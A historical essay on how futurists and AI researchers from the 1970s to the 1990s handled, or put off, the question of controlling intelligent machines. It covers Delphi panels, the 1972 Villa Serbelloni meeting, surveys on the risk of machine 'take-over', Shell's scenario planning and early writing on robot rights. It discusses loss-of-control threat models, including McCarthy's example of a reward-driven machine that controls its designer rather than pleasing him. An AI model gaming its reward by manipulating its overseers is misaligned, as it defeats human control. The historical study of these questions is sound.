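The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 made resources an urgent concern. Even opponents of *The Limits to Growth* accepted the priority. T. J. Nagel of the American Electric Power Service Corporation argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1974 that the United States could not stop its energy use from growing, and that there was little point in worrying about the year 2000 unless the country solved its supply problem by the 1980s. AI's founders also took up the resource crises. Kelly's *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky imagined progress,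 devotes a chapter to them.

Futurists' attention had begun to shift before the Club of Rome study *The Limits to Growth* came out. By then Oxenfeldt (1973), a professor of business at Columbia University, had already finished *Futurism*, a survey of the profession for the US Office of Naval Research. He looked at the eight subjects that Daniel Bell's Commission on the Year 2000 had assigned to working groups, one of which was the social impact of the computer. He was surprised that the list left out population, resources, energy and ecology, and perhaps also that it included the computer, though he granted that this subject was broad enough to cover some key issues. His own list of what futurists considered important in social change has twelve headings. The computer appears on it once, as a kind of hardware, between chemistry and electronics.

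Oxenfeldt wrote that one of futurists' main purposes was to foresee misfortunes in time to avert them, and that they would forecast on a vital subject even when they were almost certain to be wrong. By that standard, the lack of good evidence about thinking machines was no reason to avoid forecasting about them, as long as someone considered the subject vital.

### Cross-impact analysis

A Delphi panel forecasts each event separately, although some events on its list may help or prevent others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had run the 1964 study, developed cross-impact analysis to account for these interactions. The analyst lists the events along the top and side of a table, then considers how each event, if it occurred, would change the probability of each of the others.

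Oxenfeldt illustrates the method with a panel's forecasts for 1990. Two of the events are limited control of the weather, with a probability of 20%, and an end to crop damage from weather, with a probability of 30%. Call them A and B. A rule of probability connects them:

P(B) = P(A)P(B|A) + P(not A)P(B|not A)

P(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. The rule adds the probability that crop damage ends with weather control to the probability that it ends without it. Suppose the experts think weather control would raise the chance of ending crop damage to 70%. The first probability is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the second must be 0.16 to reach the panel's 0.30. Since the probability of not having weather control is 0.8, the chance of ending crop damage without it must be 0.16 ÷ 0.8, or 20%.

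The analyst can use this to check whether the experts' estimates are consistent. If they say that crop damage has a 30% chance of ending even without weather control, the total comes to 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38, which contradicts their original 30%, so they have to revise at least one estimate. The analyst can also update the forecast when there is news. If a breakthrough raises the probability of weather control to 50%, the probability of ending crop damage rises to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 45%.

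The work grows quickly with the number of events. Four events require 12 judgments about how one event affects another, and the 25 developments that the RAND automation panel dated would require 600. Oxenfeldt doubted that anyone understood social change well enough to make such judgments reliably. He thought the main benefit was that forecasters had to spell out their assumptions.

Every row and column in the table is an event that somebody has already listed. The formula divides the future into worlds with A and worlds without A, and an unlisted event may occur in either. If the experts have never thought of that event, they make their estimates for A and B as if it will not happen, and nobody can discover this by doing arithmetic on the table. With the 1964 automation list, an analyst could have worked out how a machine with an IQ above 150 would affect the prospects for a guaranteed income,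 but not how it would affect people's chances of losing control of their machines, because the list contained no such event.

If somebody had added it, the method would have been quite useful. Let A be the discovery of a reliable way to control intelligent machines before anyone builds one, and let B be loss of control. The difference between P(B|not A) and P(B|A) is a rough estimate of the discovery's value. A panel that put these probabilities at 40% and 10% would have made a strong case for paying people to look for it.

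### Sackman's criticism of Delphi

The probabilities in such tables usually came from Delphi panels. In April 1974 RAND, where Delphi began, published an attack on the method, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications, and compared the usual practice with the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for questionnaires and for experiments on people.

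Sackman found considerable evidence that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. Delphi organisers chose their experts unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complex issues. He also thought that the agreement at the end of a study came more from group suggestion than from real consensus. The 1964 study gives this some support, because Gordon and Helmer asked only the people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves. A busy panelist could avoid having to explain his date by moving it toward the middle.

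Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi organisers did not check their results against independent evidence. Helmer and Nicholas Rescher had proposed testing experts in this way in 1959, so Sackman was holding Delphi to its founders' own standard. He recommended that governments and companies drop the conventional method until somebody showed by experiment that it worked. He admitted that he had suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not compare Delphi systematically with rival forecasting methods, which might have done worse.

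Defenders replied in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* the following year. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but objected that a bad application does not discredit the method. Joseph Coates thought Sackman had missed the point. In his view, people turn to Delphi when a problem is too complex for anything better, and its value lies in careful deliberation rather than accurate data.

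Coates's defence of Delphi is reasonable, but it gives up the test that Helmer and Rescher had proposed. If Sackman was right, the 1964 panel's median date of 1990 was worth very little. Coates's argument would still justify holding a panel on thinking machines for the discussion it provoked, but the 1964 panel had not discussed control.

### Ten men at the Villa Serbelloni

AI researchers discussed the social implications of machine intelligence at a meeting of ten men, held from 11 to 15 June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como and funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives. The organiser was Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University and had been a close friend of Good's when both were wartime codebreakers.

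Nearly all the men came from AI research or the computer industry, and none was a professional futurist. They included John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

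Michie circulated Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, but not Norbert Wiener's article. He took his themes largely from a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who did not attend. Gregory thought the most important questions concerned responsibility, and that nobody could settle them by measuring outcomes because they were moral questions. Michie nevertheless had the participants fill in the same questionnaire on the first and last days. Its questions included how many years it would take to build a machine with roughly adult human intelligence, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

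Cordell Green of Stanford wrote up the discussion. The group feared that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Autonomous networks that ran a city might disregard human values. Political megalomaniacs might use machine intelligence to gain power, and countries might enter "cut-throat competition" over it.

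In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described how people might lose control of a city. Engineers would first link the ordinary computers that managed telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banking. Later they would add programs that could plan and make decisions, which would be a by-product of work on robots for exploring space and the oceans. City dwellers might eventually depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This danger differs from Good's intelligence explosion because none of the machines has to be more intelligent than a person, and nobody has to decide to put them in charge.

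The group proposed programs to teach people to use intelligent systems, procedures for auditing computer programs, and research on "program-understanding programs", which would examine other programs and work out what they do. People can do this for a short program by reading it, but not for a system that runs a city.

The men at the villa were well equipped for this research. McCarthy had helped found the mathematical theory of computer programs, Peter Landin had done important work on defining precisely what a program means, and Alan Robinson had invented a leading method of proving theorems by computer. Their proposal was much closer to a technical method for keeping control of machines than the RAND automation panel's ten remedies were, and a graduate student could have started work on it in 1972. It was incomplete, though, because people can know exactly what a program will do and still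 have given it the wrong purpose, which was Wiener's main concern.

The group did not commit itself to any such work. In a conclusion they all signed, the participants acknowledged that developments in computing already had many increasingly important social consequences. They then asked for more time for machine intelligence to be "developed to any significant degree".

### Why they waited

Powell shows that McCarthy attended the meeting, although an earlier history of AI claims he refused because it was too soon to speculate. He did hold that view, but Powell calls the argument disingenuous, since the participants speculated about the future throughout the meeting. In her view, they put off acting on the risks because they feared for their funding and had faith in their own technology.

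Michie's funding really was at risk. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was assessing British AI research for the government, and when Michie settled the final agenda, he knew that Lighthill's report would shift money away from work like his. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats, with "social responsibility" in the title. By June 1972 the title had "social implications" instead, and the group was to consider benefits too. Green's report lists roughly as many benefits as risks. The benefits include computer aids for artists and a richer mental life for ordinary citizens.

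In McCarthy's case, Powell gives more weight to faith in the technology. McCarthy had planned to tell the meeting that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". On that view, people would make better decisions about AI by waiting until they had it.

Powell's evidence on funding is mostly timing and Michie's letters about Lighthill. She leaves to further research how the two motives combined in each participant. Michie's conduct counts against giving funding too much weight, because he had more to lose from Lighthill's report than most of the others, yet he was the one who kept trying to continue the discussion.

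McCarthy repeated his argument the following year in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He wrote that people would be able to prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to. He thought nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war, and expected the main danger to come from bad people using AI successfully in a conflict. He argued that little could or should be done yet about keeping AI under control, because the technology for doing so should be based on a better understanding of how intelligence works.

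People could build an uncontrollable machine by mistake, even though nobody would gain from it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory gained nothing from bankruptcy, but he caused it by giving his plant the wrong goal. McCarthy's point about understanding is stronger, since it is hard to design controls for a machine without knowing how it works. But it justifies waiting only if researchers will understand intelligence before they build a machine that has it.

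McCarthy expected that they would, because he thought the most likely way to build such a machine was to work out the principles of intelligence and program them into a computer. He also knew of an alternative, building a system that improved itself without anyone understanding the improvements, but thought it might be dangerous. A machine programmed to make its designer press a reward button, for example, might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy considered the existing attempts too primitive to worry about. He was right about the machines of 1972, but as Powell notes, researchers later largely abandoned the approach he favoured for neural networks. Researchers train these networks on examples instead of writing out rules, so they can build a capable system without first understanding how it works.

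Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little interest. He tried to arrange another meeting at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. Besides AI researchers, he invited an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. Two years before the Serbelloni meeting, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) had also suggested something more permanent, an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

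### What the experts expected

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered the same questions as the Serbelloni group. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes it as unclear whether Michie ran this poll himself. He probably did, since Powell's archival evidence shows that Michie had handed out the questionnaire at the villa.

According to Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts, 27% of the computer scientists surveyed expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, later than the RAND automation panel's date of 1990 for its high-IQ machine. The computer scientists do not seem to have indicated how confident they were.

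About half of those who answered the question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs considered the risk "negligible". Most of the others considered it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

In 1972 nearly half of the respondents, all of them in or close to the field, thought there was a serious risk that machines would take over. The result is striking, even though the poll was small and respondents could interpret "substantial" in very different ways. Michie plotted the answers about dates on a graph but gave the answers about a take-over only one sentence near the end of his article. Gordon and Helmer had asked their panel on war what people could do to reduce the risk, but Michie did not ask his respondents this about a take-over.

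A group of AI researchers went further and ran a full Delphi study. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute listed products that might come from AI research, then asked 41 AI experts when each would appear and what effects it would have. The panel included members of the council that ran the field's international conference.

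They also tried out an initial list of 21 products on engineers at a workshop in San Francisco. The engineers played consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., which had hired some of the best people in the field and now had to decide what to sell. They considered which products were feasible, how to market them and how the products would affect society.

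IEEE Spectrum published some of the results, with drawings of the machines.

| Product | Prototype expected |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic identification by voice, face or fingerprints | Late 1970s |
| Automatic medical diagnosis | About 1980 |
| Factory robot with vision and hand control | About 1980 |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s |
| System that monitors incoming information and draws conclusions | Early 1980s |
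| Typewriter that takes dictation | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s |

Firschein and his colleagues discussed the effects at some length. Factory workers and secretaries might lose their jobs, and governments might use the identification and monitoring systems to watch their citizens. People who got conversation and companionship from machines might have less contact with one another. Decisions might be left to fewer people, and society might come to depend completely on machines for economic forecasts.

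They also worried about safety. Some experimental robots could already move fast enough to injure people, and a machine that was strong, mobile and unpredictable would be extremely dangerous around children. If a machine's program contained its designer's judgments, somebody had to decide whether those judgments were antisocial and find a way to check them. They proposed a review board of AI researchers with legal and political advisers, similar to the boards that review safety and ethics in medicine. It could recommend laws, establish standards and suggest guidelines for robots that worked near people.

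This was a practical idea, and more than the RAND panel had suggested. But Firschein and his colleagues had organised their study around products, so they thought of safety as product safety. A guard rail or a better sensor can reduce the risk of an industrial robot hitting a worker. None of the products in the table was a machine that could outwit the people responsible for it. They had some reason to concentrate on nearer-term concerns, since they started from the view that machines were still far from the complexity of human thought.

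Their study is also a rare case of futurists and AI researchers working on the subject together. The Institute for the Future's Delphi experts tried out the questionnaire and suggested changes. The team also used a technique developed by the institute's Andrew Lipinski to adjust for how participants rated their own expertise. The best experts tended to be modest and the novices did not, so most people called themselves moderately expert. Each participant needed about five hours for the three rounds, and some of those who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. The futurists contributed their knowledge of surveys, but there is no sign that they raised the question of control.

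Unlike the futurists, the AI researchers knew how to build and analyse programs, had read Good, and in some cases took the danger seriously. They also used the futurists' methods to study it. Yet they did not start a research program either, so technical ignorance cannot fully explain why the futurists did not start one. A lack of ideas cannot fully explain it either, since the Serbelloni group had proposed a technical line of research. Both groups lacked a reason to begin immediately and anyone willing to fund the work.

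### The fall in AI's standing after 1973

For a short time, it seemed that AI researchers might stay interested in the social effects of their work. Their international conference in 1973 devoted three sessions to funding, applications and impact, which *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) called a "timely burst of attention". But the field soon lost much of its credibility.

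AI researchers had raised high expectations. In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. Journalists raised expectations further. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which Minsky angrily denied saying. Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate how extreme the early forecasts were, but he places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

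Lighthill submitted his survey of AI in 1972, and it came out the following year. He divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a middle category, "building robots", which was supposed to connect the two. He thought the robot work had achieved little and wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical applications. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out what most AI researchers believed they were doing, which was studying intelligence as a subject in its own right. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) set out both sides, with comments by Michie among others. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time.

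Historians disagree about how severe the decline was. Some date the disappointment from 1966, when an American committee reported that machine translation had not achieved what was promised. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, considered the years from about 1975 to 1985 a boom because industry and government funded promising applications. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively in 1974, and said the problems did not begin to look much harder until a few years later.

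The histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s, most AI researchers had begun to realise how difficult it would be to match human intelligence. They turned from general problem-solvers to programs with expert knowledge of a single subject, and after about 1973 few of them discussed human-level machines as a prospect for the next few decades. So funding could return to the field without researchers again asking what such machines might do.

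The decline therefore weakened the case for early work on controlling AI. A researcher who warned that machines might take over had to assume that somebody would succeed in building them, and the field had already embarrassed itself by promising that. People who thought AI was a failure could accuse him of exaggeration, and colleagues who needed their grants could accuse him of bad timing. A futurist who consulted the experts in the late 1970s would mostly have heard that the subject could wait.

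Hardly anyone seems to have asked experts when to expect human-level AI. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005, thirty-three years after Michie's poll.

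## Scenario planning for companies and governments, 1970s to 1990s

While AI researchers were putting off the question of control, futurists were finding new customers in large companies. In December 1969 Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute began a study of the future of the corporation. It offered companies scenario planning, in which planners write a few contrasting futures and test decisions against them. Kahn had first used the method on nuclear war.

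*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes why companies were open to scenario planning. Their forecasts mostly extrapolated recent figures such as earnings, cash flow and national income, and by the end of the 1960s many corporate planners blamed these forecasts for enormous bad investments. Energy companies, for instance, had invested so much in chemicals and nuclear power that they had far more capacity than they could use.

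Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, approached Kahn to find out whether his scenarios would work for business. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, explains that Kahn's scenarios were hypothetical sequences of events, much like a film's plot summary. Kahn did not attach probabilities to them because he meant them as planning tools, not forecasts.

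### Shell's first scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead, on the assumption that the world would go on much as before. That year it also gave Ted Newland, a company veteran, a cubicle in its London headquarters and told him to think about the future. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell employees, reports that he got almost no further instructions. Early studies of the year 2000 suggested that Shell could not keep expanding as it had, and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. The company then asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look 15 years ahead.

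In 1970 Wack's group at Shell's French company picked two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Each could go either way, which gave four scenarios. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that the scenarios were nearly useless for making decisions, because they only combined uncertainties everybody knew about and pointed to simple strategies that contradicted one another.

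The exercise taught Wack to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can be sure of a flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive.

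Wack's team looked for the predetermined elements in the oil market by working out what each producing country would do in its own interest. Oil companies wanted Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government could not usefully spend that much income. It would do better to leave the oil in the ground than to bank money that inflation would erode. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink after about five years, so Iran would want higher prices instead of higher production. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money, so the team concluded that the producers would hold back supply.

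Wack's team at Shell studied powerful actors whose aims conflicted with the company's plans, and predicted their behaviour from those aims. Alignment requires similar reasoning. Planners could have reasoned the same way about an intelligent machine, provided they thought of it as an actor rather than equipment.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. Three began with a disruption of the oil supply in 1975. The other three assumed that there would somehow be enough energy, and their main purpose was to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as before. Wack called one of them the "three-miracles" scenario:

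- Shell's exploration staff saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but all the provinces would have to succeed together. (With only three provinces, and independent luck in each, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.)
- The producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers.
- Since nobody would have any spare capacity, there could be no wars in the region, no accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand.

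The presentation impressed the managers, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on it. Wack decided that he had to change how managers pictured the world, not just give them a good document. His team was already warning them with a new set of scenarios when the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973 and persuaded most of the doubters.

Wack credits the scenarios with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date, and with helping its national companies to respond independently. In 1981, after war between Iran and Iraq had led other companies to stockpile oil, Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. But Wack was describing his own work, and he did not systematically compare Shell with companies that planned in other ways. Shell had also warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, and concluded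 from those talks that they would react only after the crisis had arrived.

In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) consider Shell's later scenarios perhaps less farsighted than its earlier ones but much more influential, because senior managers took more responsibility for them. But most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to use them to make real decisions, according to the business magazine *strategy+business*.

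### The consultants' version

Peter Schwartz took the method to a much wider market. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz*, he directed a centre at the research institute SRI International that wrote scenarios for companies and governments, then led Shell's scenario team from 1982 to 1986. In 1987 or 1988 he and Napier Collyns, another Shell planner, founded Global Business Network, a consultancy in the San Francisco area. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* describes the firm as a network of dozens of companies and more than 100 professionals, including the musician Brian Eno, the novelist William Gibson and Eric Drexler, known for his ideas about nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). In *The Art of the Long View*, Schwartz drew on exercises he had run for the White House, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the telephone company BellSouth and others.

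Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher had wanted experts with a record of predictions that other people could check. Scenario consultants made no predictions, so they had no such record. Fosbrook argues that by the mid-1980s companies relied instead on consultants' personal authority as "thought leaders".

A scenario exercise in Schwartz's style begins with a decision the client has to make, such as whether to build a refinery. Finding the right question can take months. When Joseph Jaworski took over Shell's scenario team, he spent his first six months interviewing more than 100 executives for three or four hours each.

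The planners then list the driving forces, such as prices, laws, technology and public opinion, and rank them by how much they matter to the decision and how uncertain they are. Forces that are important but fairly certain go into every story. The two forces that are both highly important and highly uncertain, more so than the rest, become the axes of a two-by-two table, and the planners write one story for each cell. They work out how each possible decision would fare in each story. Finally they choose signposts, early events from which the client could recognize which story was coming true.

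Consultants came to treat this table as the standard method and often credited it to Shell. But Wilkinson and Kupers say it was never central to Shell's practice and that Schwartz promoted it at Global Business Network. Wack had tried such a table in France and found it disappointing.

### Why the stories carried no probabilities

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. Companies learn to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail when the world changes, which is when companies need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was 2.1% growth for the American economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. This is an argument only against giving a single forecast. A forecaster who had put the chance of a recession at 30% would have given his clients a useful warning.

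Shell's planners avoided probabilities and asked only that a scenario be plausible. At first Wack let his team consider any scenario they could not rule out by logic, but he found that this produced too many. Wilkinson and Kupers contrast Shell's approach with that of American planners, who came to assign likelihoods to outcomes. Kahn's own scenarios were closer to Shell's in this respect.

Scenario planners chose their methods largely because of how managers behaved. When Shell's team presented three scenarios, managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the team normally wrote two. Stories also let people discuss an unwelcome possibility without having to argue for or against it. Schwartz advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios because clients might then take only the most likely one seriously.

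Wack relied on judgments of probability more than this rule suggests. He used the exploration staff's 30% estimate to discredit the three miracles, and he thought the supply crisis was the most likely outcome. Because the finished scenarios left out numbers, a client could learn that a disaster was plausible but not whether its chance was nearer 1% or 20%, so he could not tell how much to spend on preventing it. Forecasters who score their probabilities later raised this objection.

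### An illustration

Suppose that in 1995 a car parts maker hires consultants to help it decide whether to build a large new plant. The plant should run for 15 years, so the consultants look ahead to 2010.

The consultants find that a third of the firm's skilled workers will reach retirement age by then. These workers are already on the payroll, so the consultants treat their aging as predetermined and include it in every scenario. Interest rates and fuel prices matter too, but the consultants judge two other forces to be more important and more uncertain: how much factory work machines will be able to do, and how freely parts will cross borders.

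| | Open trade | Restricted trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Machines do some of the work** | Production moves to countries with low wages | Local firms compete for scarce skilled workers |
| **Machines do nearly all the work** | A few automated plants supply the whole world | Each country builds automated plants of its own |

A large plant designed for hundreds of workers makes sense only in the top right cell, and even there it may be short of staff. The consultants therefore recommend a smaller plant with room to add robots. Their signposts are the progress of trade talks and the price of a robot compared with a welder's yearly wage.

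This advice is useful, but even in the bottom row, where machines do nearly everything, the consultants treat machine intelligence as a business condition, like the price of steel. It affects how many people the firm needs and which of its competitors survive. The table has no variable for what the machines themselves would pursue.

At a 1995 scenario workshop on whether a firm should build a plant, somebody could have proposed machine alignment as an axis, with machines that do what the managers intend at one end and machines that pursue something else at the other. The consultants would have ranked it, like the other forces, by its uncertainty and its bearing on the decision. It was uncertain, but it had little bearing on whether to build the plant, so they would have chosen trade policy instead. The firm bought its machines from suppliers and had no say in how they learned, and few experts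 at the time expected machines that could outwit their owners by 2010.

A longer planning horizon would be of limited help, because companies discount distant losses. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a company values a loss of $1 million in 15 years at about $239,000 today. It values the same loss in 50 years at about $8,500, which would justify little spending on consultants.

If a laboratory that hoped to build a machine more capable than its own staff had used the same method to ask what could go wrong, the machine's aims would have been an obvious axis, as they are in some AI scenarios of the 2020s. The car-parts maker is more typical of consultants' clients. Shell's 1995 scenarios included "Just Do It!", in which success went to those who used the latest technology to seize opportunities quickly.

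### What clients heard about AI

Andy Hines, a futurist, researched and forecast AI as a consultant in the 1990s. He worked with Joseph Coates, who had defended Delphi against Sackman's criticism in 1975. Hines remembers their forecasts as cautious. They told clients that AI had great long-term potential but would be harder in the short term than people thought. The projects they looked at included Doug Lenat's attempt to write down common sense in a form computers could use, which people at the time expected to be very difficult and slow.

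This was fairly good forecasting, and better than the 1964 RAND panel's median date of 1990 for a machine with a very high IQ. But it was only about timing and difficulty. When people ask Hines whether some new advance in AI or robotics is real, he usually replies that the technology will work eventually, but that people may not want or accept it, so its use is further off. A client needs to know this before investing, but it doesn't cover whether the machine will do what people want once they have accepted it.

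In those years Hines jokingly defined AI as whatever computer science had not figured out yet. People do tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works. But under this definition no client ever owns any AI, so the problem of controlling it can always be left for later.

Technology panels also concentrated on dates. About every five years since 1971, Japan's government has asked large numbers of experts when new technologies will arrive. In the 1990s William Halal of George Washington University ran a series of Delphi surveys on emerging technologies, and *The Futurist* published results in 1997. Both continued the approach of the 1964 RAND study. If Muehlhauser is right that nobody surveyed experts about human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, these panels must have estimated dates for narrower achievements.

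The 1997 article alone cannot show which questions about AI *The Futurist* covered in the 1980s and 1990s. Only a search of the back issues could show whether the magazine published anything on uncontrollable machines.

### How much clients explain

Consultants had an obvious reason not to study the control of machines, since their clients were paying for answers to other questions. The idea was available to Global Business Network, because Drexler, one of its members, had discussed the dangers of advanced AI in a 1986 book. But scenario planners took a risk when they strayed too far from a client's concerns. Shell's top managers largely ignored their own team's scenarios in the 1980s, and one explanation is that the team wrote too much about the world and too little about energy and Shell. The company came close to shutting down its scenario operation at least three times.

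Shell also provides contrary evidence, because it paid for work on a slow and distant danger. In the mid-1980s its chairman, Lo van Wachem, told the scenario team to consider how concern about sustainability would affect the energy business. One of the team's two 1989 scenarios described a world where the environment dominated politics and energy companies had little room to grow. Wilkinson and Kupers write that this work took years but changed opinion within the company. In 1998 Shell published one of the first acknowledgments of climate change by a major energy company.

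Scenarios can include a distant danger if it threatens the client's business and one of the client's leaders asks about it. Climate change, for example, threatened the product Shell sold. A computer company might have taken a similar interest in intelligent machines, but after the disappointments in AI research in the 1970s, it had little reason to expect them soon.

Futurists who worked without clients are a better test of the explanation. Some were paid by universities, and the World Futures Studies Federation had no company to please. The 1964 RAND study wasn't tied to a company's decision either, yet its organisers settled for a question about an IQ test. The Club of Rome's modellers chose to study population and resources. Without clients, futurists were free to study the control of machines but had no particular reason to do so.

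Some of the restraint came from futurists' own idea of their job. Hines still tries not to take a public position on how AI will turn out, both because he is very uncertain and because he worries that a futurist who takes a position on one future will start to advocate it. No client imposed this rule on him, and it is sensible for someone who helps others consider several futures. An alignment researcher, however, has to start from the position that loss of control would be bad enough to justify years of work on preventing it.

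## Robot rights and the critical turn in futures studies, 1981 to 1998

Some futurists with no client to please took positions on intelligent machines in the 1980s, mostly about the law. In *Frankenstein unbound*, Lehman-Wilzig (1981) asked how courts should deal with a robot that commits a crime. McNally and Inayatullah (1988) argued in *The rights of robots* that robots would one day have rights. These two articles, both published in the journal *Futures*, and Inayatullah's 1998 sequel are probably the closest the profession came to a sustained line of work on intelligent machines.

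### Crime and liability

Sam Lehman-Wilzig was a political scientist in Israel with a side interest in the future. His list of publications, *Future Technology & Society*, includes an essay on science fiction as prediction and a chapter on politics that the World Future Society reprinted in its bulletin. Harris (2022) writes in *The History of AI Rights Research* that his robot article began as a paper for a 1979 symposium on the humanities in a computerised world. About half of the article deals with the threats powerful AI might pose to humanity, and the rest with the law.

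Lehman-Wilzig began with what machines could do. He wrote that researchers had already built, or proved possible, machines that:

- imitate any other machine
- show curiosity, and recognise themselves and others of their kind
- learn from their mistakes
- create things, and look for purposes to fulfil
- reproduce themselves with random changes, so that complex machines can evolve from simple ones
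- repair themselves, and so last indefinitely

The evidence for these powers varies widely. The first rests on a mathematical result about general-purpose computers. The second rests on small wheeled robots built by the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, which steered by light and jittered in front of a mirror because they were reacting to their own lamps. Calling that self-recognition overstates what they did. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in theory how a machine could reproduce itself. In 1981 no machine came close to having all six powers.

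Lehman-Wilzig defended looking so far ahead on the ground that people cannot tell in advance whether something is impossible or merely unlikely. Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, warns that mixing fiction with existing or foreseeable technology can arouse fears that hold back useful machines, and lead to rules that ignore the differences between kinds of robots. This is a good reason not to base liability rules for hospital robots on fiction, but a weaker objection to early research, which costs little and imposes no rules on anyone.

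Lehman-Wilzig sorted the harm that intelligent machines might do into four kinds, then reviewed the legal categories a court might apply to such machines.

| Legal model | What the law would assume about the robot |
| --- | --- |
| Product | It is a complex machine with no will of its own |
| Dangerous animal | It moves by itself and has some kind of awareness |
| Slave | It is property that can understand orders |
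| Person of diminished capacity | It is legally independent but poor at understanding consequences |
| Child | It is capable in some ways but immature |
| Agent | It acts for somebody else and under that person's orders |

He thought the most critical step was from treating a machine as a product to treating it as a dangerous animal. This would hardly change who paid for the damage, but he argued that the court would have accepted that the machine had something like consciousness, and that the higher categories would inevitably follow. That seems too strong, since courts have long applied special rules to dangerous dogs without giving them a higher legal status. The comparison with animals is still in use. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) describes a proposal by the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock to classify AI agents as Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes or wolves,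 depending on how domesticated or dangerous they are.

Lehman-Wilzig came fairly close to the alignment problem. He took seriously the possibility that a machine might do harm nobody had ordered, and he cited two of Norbert Wiener's books for the claims about learning and purpose. But the legal categories mainly determine who is responsible after a machine has done harm. They can also prevent some harm, because a manufacturer who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to design carefully, but the threat of a lawsuit does not help the manufacturer work out how to give a machine the right purpose. The threat is also useless against a machine that nobody can stop, because a court can enforce its judgment only while people are in charge.

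*The Legal Rights of Robots* (Freitas, 1985), a lighter article written for law students, came even closer to a technical point. It discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, and the second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Freitas, a California lawyer, noticed that a person could therefore order a robot to steal, or to destroy property, other robots or itself. The robot would be following its rules perfectly but doing something their author presumably did not want. Freitas took this as a sign that people would one day demand rights to protect robots from such abuse, whereas an engineer would take it as a reason to write better rules.

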